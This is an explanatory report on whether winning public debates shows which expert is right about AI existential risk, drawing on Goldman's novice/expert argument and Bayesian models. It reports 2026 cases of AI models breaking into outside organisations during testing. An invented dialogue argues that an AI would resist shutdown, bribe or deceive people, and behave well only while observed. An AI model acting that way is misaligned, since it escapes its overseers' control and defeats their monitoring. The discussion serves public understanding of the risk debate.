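# Public debate performance as evidence of which AI risk expert is right

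## Why people look to debates to settle the dispute over AI risk

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, a possibility usually called AI existential risk. The disagreement rests on technical claims about how companies train AI systems and how well anyone can control them, and most people have no way to check those claims. Many instead follow experts' debates on stage, on podcasts or in exchanges of open letters, and side with whoever argues better. Whether they should depends on how closely arguing well is linked to being right. Philosophers have debated that link, and experimenters have tried to measure it.

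### The dispute in late 2026

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes roughly two schools of thought about AI. One expects a technological revolution as large as the industrial revolution or the internet, but does not expect AI to replace everything people do yet. The other thinks superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could be less than three years away and powerful enough to destroy the world.

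The worried side argues that AI systems could improve very fast if they take over AI research. Nobody has yet shown how to make a system far more capable than its makers reliably pursue the goals they intend, which is the problem of alignment. A capable enough system with other goals might then take control, and people might be unable to take it back. In a post that Marcus reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and writes that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s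 human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are deeply concerned too. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI.

LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Other sceptics dispute other steps in the argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he does not believe that they are trying to take over, and he complains that nobody has explained in detail how motive and ability would lead to every human's death. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole framing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute,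 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without anyone needing to think of them as a separate species.

The two camps also don't divide neatly into those who build AI and those who don't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, which the shortest timelines depend on.

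Events in 2026 intensified the dispute but did not settle it. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga recounts these incidents in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) and notes that they seemed to reflect one of the biggest fears about AI, though some observers pointed out that people had switched off guardrails beforehand. LeCun says the systems did what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on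 safeguards.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the break-ins happened. They disagree about what the break-ins imply for much more capable systems, which nobody can examine yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, guided by more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, at levels too low to enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

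Waiting does not provide a clean test either. Only the catastrophe itself would conclusively prove the worried side's claim. Its absence proves little, because most worried researchers speak in probabilities. If the chance of extinction within a decade were exactly 10%, humanity would survive the decade nine times in ten, just as LeCun expects. Forecasts with dates are easier to test. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander helped to write "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025. In one version, AI kills almost everybody in mid-2030. If that does not happen, that version will be refuted, but Alexander's own estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of extinguishing humanity will not be, since he has attached no dates to it, as Pinker points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and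 Kapoor (2025) compare their own outlook with that of "AI 2027" and conclude that a middle ground is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding the other.

### A spectator who cannot check

Suppose that Ruth, a school nurse, has to decide whether to vote for a candidate who wants to slow AI down. Many people face the same question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an American poll in which 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

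Ruth opens a two-hour video of two AI researchers, only one of whom fears human extinction. The sceptic says that the Hugging Face break-in came from a badly built sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a system under test. The worried researcher replies that training rewards a system for finishing its tasks, so a capable enough system will find a way out of any sandbox, and better sandboxes will only delay it. To weigh these claims, Ruth would need to know how OpenAI had built the sandbox, whether a sound one would have contained the system, what tendencies training produces, and whether those tendencies will appear in future systems. She knows none of this. Some of the information is in company records, and some of it nobody knows.

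That makes Ruth a novice, meaning someone who must choose between disagreeing experts and cannot check their specialist claims. Being a novice does not depend on intelligence, so a heart surgeon or a judge on a high court may be a novice about AI.

A layperson could try a few shortcuts before relying on a debate. Credentials don't settle the dispute, because there are Turing Award winners on both sides. She could instead check what most researchers believe, but survey results conflict. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of the question was about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Its 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean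 is so much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, which Alexander cites in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), over half gave at least 10%. Yet Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", based on a survey for which a University College London team contacted more than 4,000 researchers.

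These results may not contradict each other, since a person can put a risk at 5% and still worry more about something else. But they leave Ruth with a wide range of opinions and no way to tell which to trust. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis".

Experts also argue about motives, which look like a more promising way to settle the dispute. Marcus holds that talk of doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Alexander replies that researchers with no tie to those companies are just as concerned. Ruth could also ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey question, and its title gives the result. But such models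 learn from what people write, including about this dispute, so it is doubtful how far their answer counts as a separate opinion.

Unlike these shortcuts, a debate seems to let Ruth leave the checking to the experts. Each knows enough to spot the other's mistakes, and she can watch how each handles the other's criticism. But she also sees their fluency, charm, nerve and practice, and she may not be able to tell which of these she is responding to.

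### The debates that supply the evidence

Debates differ in who speaks, for how long, and who decides the result. In this report, "judge" means anyone who decides the result, whether a spectator, a tournament official or a participant in an experiment.

In an Oxford-style debate, speakers argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes before and after. The change in a side's share of the vote is its vote shift, and the side that gains more wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. The best-known example on AI risk is the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, with Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other.

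In a tournament round, trained debaters, often students, argue sides that officials assign to them. They take turns under strict time limits, and a judge or panel, instructed to set personal opinions aside, decides who argued better. Over a season each debater argues for many motions and against many others, so nobody expects speakers to believe the case they are making.

Podcast debates have looser rules. A host may steer the conversation or mostly stay out of it, and the speakers can spend twenty minutes on one point. Usually no one takes a vote, so listeners decide for themselves who won and disagree about it in the comments.

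Some experts prefer to argue in writing. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, to a public debate with money at stake, and podcasters and debating societies sent Alexander many offers to host it. Pinker declined to debate in person and published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) instead. Alexander answered ten days later with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), agreeing that in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking. Pinker replied in late November with a piece that its publisher estimated would take 52 minutes to read. In such an exchange, writers have weeks to look things up and can quote each other exactly, and readers can check the quotations, but nobody announces a winner.

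Laboratory debates differ from the other kinds because the people who set them up know the correct answer. They might choose a question about a long story that both debaters have read and the judge has not. One debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and either may be a person or an AI model. The judge picks an answer, and the researchers measure verdict accuracy, the share of judges' picks that are correct. They can't measure this for any debate about extinction. But laboratory debates have to use questions that somebody has already settled, and those may be poor substitutes for a question about systems that nobody has built.

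### What "winning" can mean

When people say that an expert won a debate, they may mean that the expert gained votes from the audience or that a judge ruled for the expert. They may also mean that the expert answered every point the opponent made while the opponent left some of the expert's points unanswered, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls dialectical superiority. Or they may mean that the expert was right. An expert can win a debate in one of these senses and lose it in another.

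In an invented debate, two engineers argue over whether a company's new sandbox will contain its next AI model. Hana says it will, and Piet says it won't. Piet argues that the sandbox lets the model download software from outside, that an earlier model got through a similar barrier, and that staff switch off safeguards when they are in a hurry. Hana answers that the downloads come only from an approved list and that the company has since repaired the fault in the earlier barrier. She doesn't address the point about staff, but adds that a monitor cuts the connection within seconds of any unusual traffic. Piet then tells a very good story about a colleague who taped a password to a screen, but he has no reply to the point about the monitor.

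Before the debate, 60% of the audience agreed with Hana, 25% agreed with Piet and 15% were undecided. Afterwards, 58% agreed with Hana, 40% agreed with Piet and 2% were undecided. Piet won the Oxford-style vote by gaining 15 percentage points while Hana lost two, although most of the audience still agreed with Hana. A tournament judge who heard the same speeches gave the round to Hana, because the monitor would defeat all of Piet's objections if it worked, and Piet didn't contest it. A careful reader of the transcript found that each speaker left a point unanswered, so neither had dialectical superiority.

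Six months later the model got out through a contractor's laptop, which neither speaker had mentioned. Piet was right about the motion, but not for any of the reasons he gave. If the contractor had left the laptop at home, the sandbox would have held and Hana would have been right, even though the speeches, the vote and the judge's decision would have been the same.

It is harder to determine which expert is right when their claims are probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% is not wrong merely because humanity survives, and a motion that AI "poses an existential threat" does not specify how large a chance counts as a threat. A reasonable standard for such claims is that the expert who is right is the one whose estimate is closer to what the evidence available at the time supports, but a novice cannot apply it.

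Ruth therefore has only the visible results to go on: votes, judges' decisions, and her own tally of which points went unanswered. Her two hours have taught her something about who is right only if correct experts win debates more often than mistaken ones do. Even then, it may not be enough to change her vote.

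## The philosophical case for trusting the expert who argues better

Alvin Goldman offers novices a reason to trust the expert who argues better. In *Experts* (2001), he was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that laypeople who rely on experts must do so blindly. Goldman thought they could sometimes do better, for example by watching two experts argue.

### Goldman's argument

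Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman wanted to know whether a novice has any comparable way to check two scientists.

He first divides experts' statements into exoteric ones, which lie outside the specialism and which a novice may be able to check, and esoteric ones, which belong to the specialism and which a novice cannot check. The claim that OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face is exoteric, because Ruth can look up the announcement, while the claim that a better sandbox would have contained the system is esoteric. Some esoteric statements use technical words that a novice doesn't know, but others are in plain English. Anyone can understand "a very capable AI would resist being switched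 off", which may make it feel easier to judge than it is.

Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of most expert arguments. That usually rules out what he calls direct argumentative justification, in which a hearer has good reason to accept an argument's premises and to think they support its conclusion. He proposes an indirect kind instead, in which the hearer infers from how each expert argued that one of them knows more, and trusts that expert's answer.

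The performance Goldman has in mind is dialectical superiority, which he distinguishes from greater debating skill. In his example, one expert answers all of the opponent's evidence with "ostensible" rebuttals, meaning replies that at least look like rebuttals, and the opponent offers none in return. The novice can see that only one expert is rebutting the other, even though she can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound.

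Two inferences then take her from the pattern to a belief about the subject:

1. *From performance to expertise.* The best explanation of the pattern is that the expert who left nothing unanswered has more information, a better method for using it, or both.
2. *From expertise to truth.* The expert who knows more is more likely to have reached the true conclusion.

This is also Goldman's answer to Hardwig. Ruth does not share an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but she may have her own reasons for thinking the expert's reasons are good. Goldman claims only that this is possible. He calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator and describes using it properly as "a very delicate matter".

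He lists four other sources of evidence: how many other experts agree with each side, how third parties rate the two experts (including their credentials), what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before. He suggests that the track record may be the best source. It requires predictions that only experts can assess at first but anyone can check later. For example, only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can see whether it happens. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction this way.

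Goldman is warier about style. An expert who replies quickly and smoothly may have already thought through the opponent's points, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as polished without the knowledge. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued in 1998 that experts' "demeanor" is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market in it. Such a market existed in the time of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, and exists today in legal systems where each side hires its own experts. When people can buy the signs of knowledge, those signs no longer show who has it. Experimenters have since measured how much fluency sways listeners.

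### Can a novice recognise a rebuttal?

Goldman's argument works only if Ruth can tell which points have been answered. She can easily keep score if any reply counts as a rebuttal, but then a speaker can do well just by always replying. The score means more if a reply has to engage with the point, but Ruth may need to know the subject to tell whether it does.

In his chapter *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann poses a dilemma for this test. Laypeople can observe how readily someone raises and answers objections, but a quack may do that as well as a real expert, or better. The test would be reliable if it counted only good objections and correct answers, but then laypeople would already need to be experts to apply it.

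Grundmann's example is a German television debate. In late 2018 the German Society for Pneumology, drawing on 400 scientific papers, argued that nitrogen oxides from traffic harm elderly and ill people even at levels below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply with 113 co-signatories. He argued that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers would die within months, since they inhale concentrations a million times higher, and that the studies had mistaken correlation for causation. In January 2019 he debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and appealed to common sense, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. Press reports the next day described a baffled audience that had found Köhler slightly more convincing. But Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming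 majority of the relevant scientists agreed with him, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never worked on the subject.

The case illustrates Brewer's worry about demeanour well, but it is weaker evidence against Goldman. Grundmann says only that Wichmann answered Köhler's points badly, not that he left them unanswered, and Goldman had already warned against judging by polish. Still, the case shows how hard it is to set polish aside. To decide whether Wichmann's studies answered the argument about smokers, a viewer would have to know how those studies separated the effects of nitrogen oxides from those of everything else in city air. Without knowing that, a viewer has little to go on except how the two men sounded.

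Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), objects more broadly that a novice who doesn't know whom to trust can't find out from any of Goldman's five sources, because using any of them well takes expertise. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions outside their own field, as a virologist might on whether lockdowns were worth their economic cost. Such judgments are usually unreliable. Levy sees no reason to expect better from a novice judging whether one climate scientist has rebutted another, and thinks differences in rhetorical skill will drive the novice's judgment. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too, but offers no measurements to support that prediction.

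The best answer to Levy begins with a point he concedes in a footnote, that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. A debate reveals such agreement. If a sceptic about AI risk concedes a point to a worried researcher, Ruth has good reason to accept it without checking it herself, since the sceptic had the most reason to dispute it and chose not to. Levy also grants that dialectical superiority can expose a speaker who knows little about an issue. His objection is strongest when both speakers know the issue well, as the leading figures in the AI dispute do.

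His own advice is to "trust well" by starting from reliable institutions and extending trust to the people and claims they endorse. That works for climate change, where the main scientific bodies agree, but it helps Ruth much less with AI, since both sides have Turing Award winners.

David Matheson's 2005 paper "Conflicting Experts and Dialectical Performance" is closer to Goldman in spirit. Its subtitle is "adjudication heuristics for the layperson", meaning rules of thumb for choosing between experts. Such rules are most promising when they concern conduct that a novice can check from a recording. Ruth doesn't need to understand machine learning to notice that a speaker has misquoted the opponent, contradicted an earlier answer or replied to a different question. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has made a similar claim about climate change. According to Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo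 (2023) in *Non experts*, she thinks that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can discover that those who deny human-caused climate change evade peer review and behave irrationally in dialogue with their critics.

Rules like these can only count against an expert. As Grundmann says of dishonesty and bias, finding them is a reason to distrust an expert, but their absence doesn't make someone an expert, since plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. The rules therefore help Ruth if one debater cheats and the other doesn't, but they can't separate two debaters who both argue fairly.

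Ruth may also keep an unfair tally without knowing it. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo point out that Goldman and most of his successors assume a competent and unbiased novice. They draw on Hugo Mercier's review of the evidence on how people assess what others tell them. People more readily accept messages that fit what they already believe, although strong arguments can persuade them of conclusions they find challenging. So two spectators who begin with opposite views of AI may watch the same exchange and disagree about which points the experts answered.

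### Why a point goes unanswered

Even if Ruth's tally is accurate and one speaker left three points unanswered, Goldman's inference from performance to expertise requires that ignorance be the best explanation for the speaker's silence. There are several other possible explanations.

Lack of time is the most obvious reason an expert might leave an argument unanswered. It takes ten seconds to assert that AI systems only repeat their training data, and perhaps five minutes to explain what is wrong with that. A speaker who has four minutes to reply to six such assertions must leave some unanswered, however much they know. This explanation is less plausible in a long podcast, and even less so in an exchange of open letters like the one between Alexander and Pinker. But a letter writer can ask friends for help, so a complete set of written answers may show what the writer's friends know as well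 as what the writer knows.

A speaker may also leave a point unanswered because they think it is irrelevant or that their conclusion stands even if the point is true. To an audience, this can look the same as being unable to answer. Experts may be especially likely to skip points this way, since they see which objections matter sooner than the audience does. An employee of an AI company may also know a good answer but have promised to keep it confidential.

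Goldman's example avoids a further difficulty because one expert answers every point and the other answers none. In most debates each speaker answers some points and drops others, so Ruth has to decide how much each dropped point matters. One unanswered objection to the central step in an argument can outweigh five to its details, but knowing which step is central is part of being an expert.

### Knowing the arguments without knowing the answer

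The inference from expertise to truth can fail, even if experts are right more often than other people. Goldman distinguishes two kinds of question that experts know about. Primary questions are those a field tries to answer, such as whether advanced AI will escape human control. Secondary questions concern the state of the debate: what evidence and arguments exist, and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in Goldman's strong sense has many true beliefs about both. In a weaker sense, someone can be an expert by mastering only the secondary questions, even if they are largely wrong about the primary ones.

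A debate mainly shows mastery of the secondary questions. To answer every objection, a speaker must know the objections and their own side's replies, but the speaker's position need not be true. Grundmann mentions the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because the shape of a skull does not reveal it. A follower of Gall who had studied every published objection could still have left a less well-read doubter without a reply.

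Goldman's two inferences are therefore strongest under different definitions of "expertise". If it means mastery of the arguments, a good performance is fair evidence of expertise, but expertise is a much weaker guide to the truth. If it means having true beliefs about the primary questions, experts are likely to be right almost by definition, but a good performance no longer shows that someone is an expert.

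Goldman's defenders can reply that knowing the arguments is a reasonable sign of knowing the answer, because in a mature science, people who study the evidence closely tend to reach the same conclusions. That reply is less convincing for AI risk, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all know the field's evidence extremely well but disagree.

If a debate mainly shows who knows the arguments, perhaps a novice should count how many experts accept each conclusion. Grundmann recommends something close to this, as long as the experts belong to a scientific community that is working properly. Goldman is more cautious, because the agreement of a guru's thousand devoted followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

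Goldman makes the point with probabilities. Suppose that a leader accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and that a follower accepts 80% of the claims the leader accepts, whether or not they are true. Both will then accept 56% of true claims and 24% of false ones. The ratio of 56 to 24, called a likelihood ratio, is the same as the ratio of 70 to 30, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence that a claim is true. More followers of the same kind would add none either.

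In his reply, "When Experts Disagree" (2006), David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. But he rejects the principle that a dependent opinion never adds support, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, review the debate over this principle. The principle might fail when, for example, Ruth doesn't know how reliable a researcher is. If she learns that several careful people defer to the researcher on everything, she has some reason to think the researcher reliable, even though none of them has checked a single claim.

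A defender of Goldman can answer that these followers do discriminate. They choose well among leaders, even if they do not test what their leader says, so they are more likely to agree with a leader who is right. Goldman's argument would then not apply to them, because it covers only followers who are equally likely to agree whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman also says that if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

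If Coady is right, debates matter less when a large majority of experts agree. A viewer of the German talk show would have done better to look up what other epidemiologists thought. Surveys of researchers conflict on AI risk, so a novice may turn back to the debate because nothing better is available.

### An exchange about switching off an AI

In an invented podcast, two researchers discuss whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI far more capable than any today. Mireille fears people could not, and Osman is confident they could.

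Mireille says that an AI trained to finish tasks has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't finish anything once it is off. Osman agrees, but says that companies also train their systems to stop on command, and that the systems on sale almost always do. Mireille replies that nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its internal workings, so a company can't be sure that an AI that stops in tests will stop later. Osman doesn't reply to this, and says instead that an AI needs electricity and chips, and that people run the power stations and factories. Mireille replies that an AI could pay or deceive those people. Osman says that somebody would notice an AI preparing to take control. Mireille replies that an AI that knew people were watching would behave well until it no longer had to.

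Mireille has answered both of Osman's points, and Osman has answered one of hers. That is less lopsided than Goldman's example, but the pattern favours her.

Because Osman agrees about the incentive to avoid being switched off, Ruth can now be fairly confident that the worried side isn't imagining it. She can partly check his reply about training by telling a chatbot to stop and seeing what happens. But the disagreement depends on whether the habit of stopping when told would survive in a far more capable system, which she can't check.

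Mireille's lead comes from Osman's silence about reading a system's goals. Goldman's inference needs that silence to come from ignorance, but this is one of the least plausible explanations, since researchers in the field discuss the point constantly. Osman may have run out of time, or he may think the point doesn't matter. A bank controls its cashiers by limiting what they can do with the money, without reading their minds, and Osman might believe that a company can control an AI in the same way. Ruth could look for his views in his written work, but she can't tell from the podcast alone why he said nothing.

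Mireille's reply about power stations draws on Ruth's knowledge that people take bribes and fall for lies. It does not show that an AI could bribe or deceive enough people, for long enough, without anyone exposing it. Mireille could have learned the reply from a popular book, so it is evidence that she knows the arguments but only weak evidence that she is right.

Her last reply removes one of Osman's grounds for confidence without providing any evidence that future systems will be dangerous. If a dangerous AI would behave well under observation, then good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and Osman can't rely on somebody noticing the danger in time. But a safe AI would also behave well under observation.

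The same is true of Mireille's performance as a whole. Even if both of her rebuttals are sound, they show only that two of Osman's reasons for feeling safe are inadequate, not how likely an AI is to try to avoid being switched off, or to succeed. A listener could accept everything she said and still put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, and that difference may matter more for Ruth's vote than who won the argument.

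## How far one debate result should move an observer

Goldman's argument gives Ruth a reason to lean towards the expert who argues better, but it doesn't establish how far she should lean. If Mireille beats Osman, Ruth might go from 50% confidence in Mireille's view to 51%, or to 95%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the right shift from 50% depends only on how often Mireille would win if she were right and how often she would win if she were wrong.

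### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3, and a probability of 50% to odds of 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American deaths in 2000. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 therefore multiplies the odds that they died by about ten. But the probability rises only from 0.9% to 8.2%, because so few Americans died that year.

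Ruth's evidence is that Mireille won the debate. For the win to raise Ruth's confidence that Mireille is right from 50% to 90%, Mireille would have to be nine times as likely to win when right as when wrong, a likelihood ratio of 9.

### A model with skill and truth in it

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real debates. The chance that Mireille (side A) wins depends on two quantities. Her skill lead, *d*, is how much better she is than Osman at winning arguments regardless of which side they are assigned, and it is negative if Osman is the better debater. The truth advantage, *t*, is how much being right raises a side's chance of winning when the skill of both sides is held fixed. Mireille wins with probability s(d + t) if she is right and s(d − t) if she is wrong, since Osman then has the truth advantage.

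Here s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Many chess rating systems use the same curve to turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

The likelihood ratio of a win for Mireille is then

s(d + t) / s(d − t) = (1 + e^(t − d)) / (1 + e^(−t − d))

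With t = 0.5, it works out as follows for an even match, a much stronger Mireille and a much weaker one.

| Mireille's lead in skill (d) | She wins if right | She wins if wrong | Likelihood ratio of a win | 50% becomes, after a win | 50% becomes, after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 1.65 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 1.13 | 53% | 29% |
| −2 | 18% | 8% | 2.40 | 71% | 47% |

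An upset is better evidence than an expected win. If Mireille is a much stronger debater than her opponent, she wins most of her debates even when she is wrong, so Ruth learns little from another win. If Mireille is much weaker, she rarely wins, but being right more than doubles her chance. With a skill gap of 2 and each speaker equally likely to be right, the weaker debater wins about 13% of the time, so Ruth will usually see the less informative result.

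As Mireille's skill falls further below Osman's, the likelihood ratio of a win by her rises towards e^(2t) but never passes it, because being right rather than wrong multiplies her odds of winning by e^(2t) whatever the skill gap. With t = 0.5 the limit is 2.72, which would take Ruth from 50% to 73%. For one debate to take Ruth from 50% to 90%, t would have to exceed 1.1 even if Mireille were far less skilled than Osman. In an even match t would have to be 2.2, which means that the expert who is right wins nine times in ten.

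The value 0.5 is only an example, and later sections cover experiments that measured how often judges pick the right side. The truth advantage could be negative on some questions, if the truth takes longer to explain than the error or sounds less sensible. A win in an even match would then be evidence against the winner. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 75% chance that t is 0.5 and a 25% chance that it is −0.5. In an even match, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.65 to 1.28, and a win raises her probability that the winner is right from 50% to only 56%.

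### When the observer does not know who is more skilled

Ruth has never seen either speaker before, so she doesn't know d. Suppose she considers −2, 0 and 2 equally likely. She should average Mireille's chance of winning over the three gaps, first assuming that Mireille is right and then assuming that she is wrong, and divide the first average by the second. The ratio is 1.36, so a win for Mireille raises Ruth's probability that Mireille is right from 50% to 58%. If Ruth knew the match was even, a win would raise it to 62%. The average gap is zero in both cases, but the increase is smaller when she doesn't know d because most wins then come from the stronger debater, and those wins are the weakest evidence of who is right.

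The same win should also change Ruth's opinion of Mireille's skill, raising the probability that Mireille is the much better debater from 33% to 58%. Ruth learns at least as much about Mireille's skill as about AI. If she thinks the skill gap is even larger but doesn't know whom it favors, with d equally likely to be −4 or 4, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.04 and the debate is almost worthless to her as evidence about AI.

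Psychologists and philosophers have built similar models of how people should treat witnesses, advisers and other sources. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio, and that there is a limit to how far a partly reliable source can move belief. In a simple version by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. If Ruth thinks a source is 60% likely to be reliable, its report can have a likelihood ratio of at most 4, enough to raise her belief in a claim from 50% to 80%, however strong the evidence it describes. The debate model has a ceiling for a similar reason, since a win, like a report, can always have a cause other than the truth.

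People seem to consider both the amount of evidence and the reliability of its source when judging a claim. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales to judge, among other things, how convinced someone should be that a new drug was safe. Some read about one experiment that had found no side effects and others about fifty, and the source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the amount of evidence and the source affected the ratings, which were particularly high when strong evidence came from a reliable source. In experiments by Harris, Hahn and colleagues (*The appeal to expert opinion*, 2016), participants' ratings also broadly matched a Bayesian model that included an expert's expertise and trustworthiness.

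The Bovens and Hartmann model also implies that hearing someone make an implausible claim should lower one's trust in them. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested this with claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium". Among 131 participants, unexpected claims lowered the source's reliability rating by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A second sample of 79 showed no clear effect, although Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch report further support for the model. The implication bears on AI risk in particular, because if Ruth finds human extinction outlandish, she may trust Mireille less as soon as Mireille mentions it, and discount everything Mireille says afterwards.

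That need not be irrational, but it means that two careful spectators can watch the same debate and end up further apart. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that this can happen to Bayesian observers simply because they start with different views of how reliable the sources are, even if their views on the question don't affect how they process the evidence. Collins and colleagues also found that people believed a claim *less* after an unreliable source made it. A spectator who regards Osman as a mouthpiece for the AI companies might treat each of his arguments as a reason to agree with Mireille.

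### More debates

If Ruth knew that Mireille and Osman were equally skilled debaters, she could soon learn a lot from a series of debates between them. If chance affected each debate independently, she could multiply the likelihood ratios. Five straight wins for Mireille would give a combined ratio of 1.65 to the fifth power, or about 12, and raise Ruth's probability that Mireille is right from 50% to 92%.

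If she doesn't know the skill gap, and again considers −2, 0 and 2 equally likely, the same five wins have a likelihood ratio of only 2.06 and raise her probability to 67%. She can't raise 1.36 to the fifth power, because the same unknown gap affects every debate, and a much better debater would also produce a run of wins.

Even an endless series of debates might not settle who is right. Suppose that Mireille wins 92% of the time. She would do that if she were right and led Osman in skill by 2, but also if she were wrong and led him by 3. Ruth can infer Mireille's total edge of 2.5 from the results, but not how much of it comes from skill. A lead of 3 is still less common than a lead of 2, which favours Mireille being right. If skill gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the likelihood ratio is 1.87. That brings Ruth's probability that Mireille is right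 to 65%, and further debates of the same kind can't raise it.

Debates between new speakers would give Ruth more evidence. If five different worried researchers each beat a different sceptic, and the skill gaps were unrelated, she could multiply her odds by 1.36 five times, or about 4.7 in total, which would raise her probability from 50% to 82%. This probably overstates the evidence, since speakers from one camp borrow each other's best lines and may all have had public speaking training that the other camp lacks.

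A neater solution is for Mireille and Osman to debate the motion twice, swapping sides. If the same speaker wins both times, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and Ruth learns only who is more skilled. The skill gap cancels out if the same side of the motion wins both times, and the likelihood ratio is then e^(2t), or 2.72, whatever d is. This cancellation depends on both speakers arguing each side with equal conviction. Tournament debaters do argue both sides, but an AI researcher who believes humanity is in danger is unlikely to argue the opposite with the same conviction.

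### Why a thousand voters are not a thousand witnesses

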